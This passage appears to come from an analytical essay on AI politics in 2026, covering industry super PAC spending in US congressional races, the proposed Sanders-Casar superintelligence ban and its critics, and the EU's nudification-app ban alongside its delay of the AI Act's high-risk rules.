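Their biggest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. One candidate, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge, who adds up federal records slightly differently, puts the total at $21.3 million, which is 42 percent of the $50.7 million that the networks spent on all the primaries.

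Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district's next representative was always likely to favour regulation. This makes the result less of a victory for light regulation than it appears. Public First had spent nearly twice as much as its rival and still lost, and neither side can show that its money decided the race.

After that primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge calculated at the end of October that only 5 percent of the industry's direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The exception was South Carolina, where super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Darline Graham for a Senate seat. (That is about 6 percent of the $79 million, so much of it probably came after Sledge's count, or he didn't rate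 the race as contested.) Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

The two networks' advertising is the clearest sign of what they believed about voters. They spent tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy, but their television and digital advertisements largely avoided mentioning AI, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026). Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since more people distrust AI companies than trust them. Public First's avoidance is more surprising, because most Americans agree with it. Its strategists may have judged that voters who support AI rules would still choose a candidate for other reasons, which fits the low priority voters gave AI.

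Other groups did campaign on AI. Guardrails Alliance, which favours regulation, attacked candidates of both parties over their positions on AI and backed Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat. El-Sayed called AI the most important issue before the election, connected it to jobs and the cost of living, and won a Senate seat. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans that year, so it is unclear whether talking about AI helped him.

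Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost, including those Public First supported. Partisanship explains these losses much better than AI does. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, finds no single mandate on AI in the Democratic victory, which stretched from Iowa and Kansas to Texas.

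*Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, which Gardner (2026) wrote with Jennifer Huddleston for the libertarian Cato Institute, rightly treats AI's part in the campaign, the questions on the ballot and the effect on policy as three separate matters. Someone who combines them could conclude from 40 local votes that the country elected a Congress to restrain AI. The local votes show that people don't want a data centre nearby, and the congressional results mostly show that voters were unhappy with the party in power.

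The money was unlikely to change elections in safe seats, but it may still have bought the goodwill of candidates who were almost certain to be in Congress the next year. Nick Penniman of Issue One expects AI companies to keep backing politicians in both parties as much as they can.

The industry also had more success with the president than with voters. According to reporting that Franzen cites, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, started discussions and circulated language that became the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on September 29, 2026. The companies committed to their own safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no regulator but leaves room for later legislation. The coalition joined a president who had resisted regulation with companies that preferred voluntary commitments, including some whose leaders had publicly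 asked for more oversight. Lobbying is the most natural explanation. Most Americans would probably like the audits, but nobody asked them whether they would prefer a law.

### The superintelligence ban: more wanted the pause than the ban

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the strictest AI bill in Congress. Artificial superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than people at almost everything. In Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary of the bill, they propose several quite different things at once:

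- a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence
- a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place
- the agency itself, with a seat in the cabinet and power to remove dangerous capabilities
- prison sentences of up to 20 years, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies that break the law
- a US policy of seeking international agreements against superintelligence

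The bill's supporters included people who build AI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, endorsed it (Cappelletti 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). Fear of catastrophe united them with the bill's progressive sponsors. The companies' leaders didn't join, although Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for more government oversight than Trump would accept.

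The bill also failed to win over some people who agree with much of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he says there is a lot to like in the proposal and that a temporary pause, even of several years, might be necessary. He opposes the bill because the ban would be permanent and the US would impose it alone. His reasoning resembles that of the Swiss voters who accepted a halt on new nuclear plants but rejected a phase-out.

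The definition causes a second problem. Under the sponsors' summary, the ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that developers could easily modify to do so. The word "match" broadens the ban, since a system can match people at many tasks long before it is smarter than everybody. The summary does not specify how many tasks count as a broad range. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw.

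Reason opposes most regulation of technology, but its objection is strong for anyone with mixed feelings. Someone who wants to stop a dangerous future system but uses today's systems every week needs to know which side of the line her chatbot falls on. If she can't tell, she may assume the worst, as many Californians seem to have done with Proposition 15. Sanders and Casar could answer that regulators have to set the line early, because a line that only a plainly superhuman system crosses would take effect too late. That is reasonable, but people would have to give up a benefit they already have to avoid a harm they have only heard about.

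Partisanship and Trump's opposition are enough to explain why the bill went nowhere. Congress hasn't voted on it, and in the autumn Republicans, who controlled both chambers, were struggling to agree even on much milder rules. Ambivalence better explains why the sponsors found so few allies in the middle, among people like Marcus who wanted the agency and perhaps the pause. In September, most respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll wanted a slowdown or a temporary stop, neither of which is a permanent ban.

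Democrats' control of the next Congress improves the odds for parts of the bill, but Casar seems to have concluded that it is too broad. In November, according to Reason, he named a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself by building better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban is easier to define and leaves today's products alone. But it doesn't address much of what worried the engineers who endorsed the original bill, since a company could still reach superintelligence with human researchers doing the work.

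### Europe's narrow ban and the delay beside it

Since December 2, 2026, EU law has prohibited "nudification" apps, which use AI to turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nude pictures (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, December 2026). The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Few bans would be easier to support than the one on nudification apps. The victims are identifiable and often young, and the harm is already happening. Almost nobody who is hopeful about AI is hopeful about this use of it, and Europeans who use AI for work give up nothing under the ban. The anxious, the hopeful and people with mixed feelings can therefore all support it. Companies that make general AI systems have to prevent this use, but few would want to defend it in public.

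The ban was part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 27. The amendment also made a far less popular change by postponing the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). High-risk systems include those that employers use to sort job applicants and banks use to judge borrowers. The first of these duties would otherwise have applied from August 2026, about sixteen months earlier.

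The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of an effort to simplify the EU's digital laws, and the European Parliament and the national governments added the ban during negotiations. Businesses had asked for more time, and they had a fair argument because the technical standards for complying weren't ready. Critics could answer that the companies had known since 2024 that the duties were coming.

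Lobbying and practical difficulty explain the delay better than public opinion does. Most Germans in the 2023 survey wanted legal requirements for AI, but few had heard of the EU's rules, and people can't easily protest the delay of a law they haven't heard of. The delay is also less visible than the package's ban on fake nude pictures. A parent understands the ban immediately, but a job applicant rejected by a computer in 2027 won't know that the employer would already have had to meet stricter rules under the original timetable.

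The ban probably made the package easier to defend, because a politician who voted for it could say she had protected children as well as helped business. The outcome doesn't show whether she would have voted for the delay without the ban. People with mixed feelings can also accept a delay more easily than a repeal, since a delay keeps the promise of protection and changes only the date. But the EU could extend the delay, as the Swiss parliament extended the halt on genetically modified crops, and this time the extension would favour the industry.
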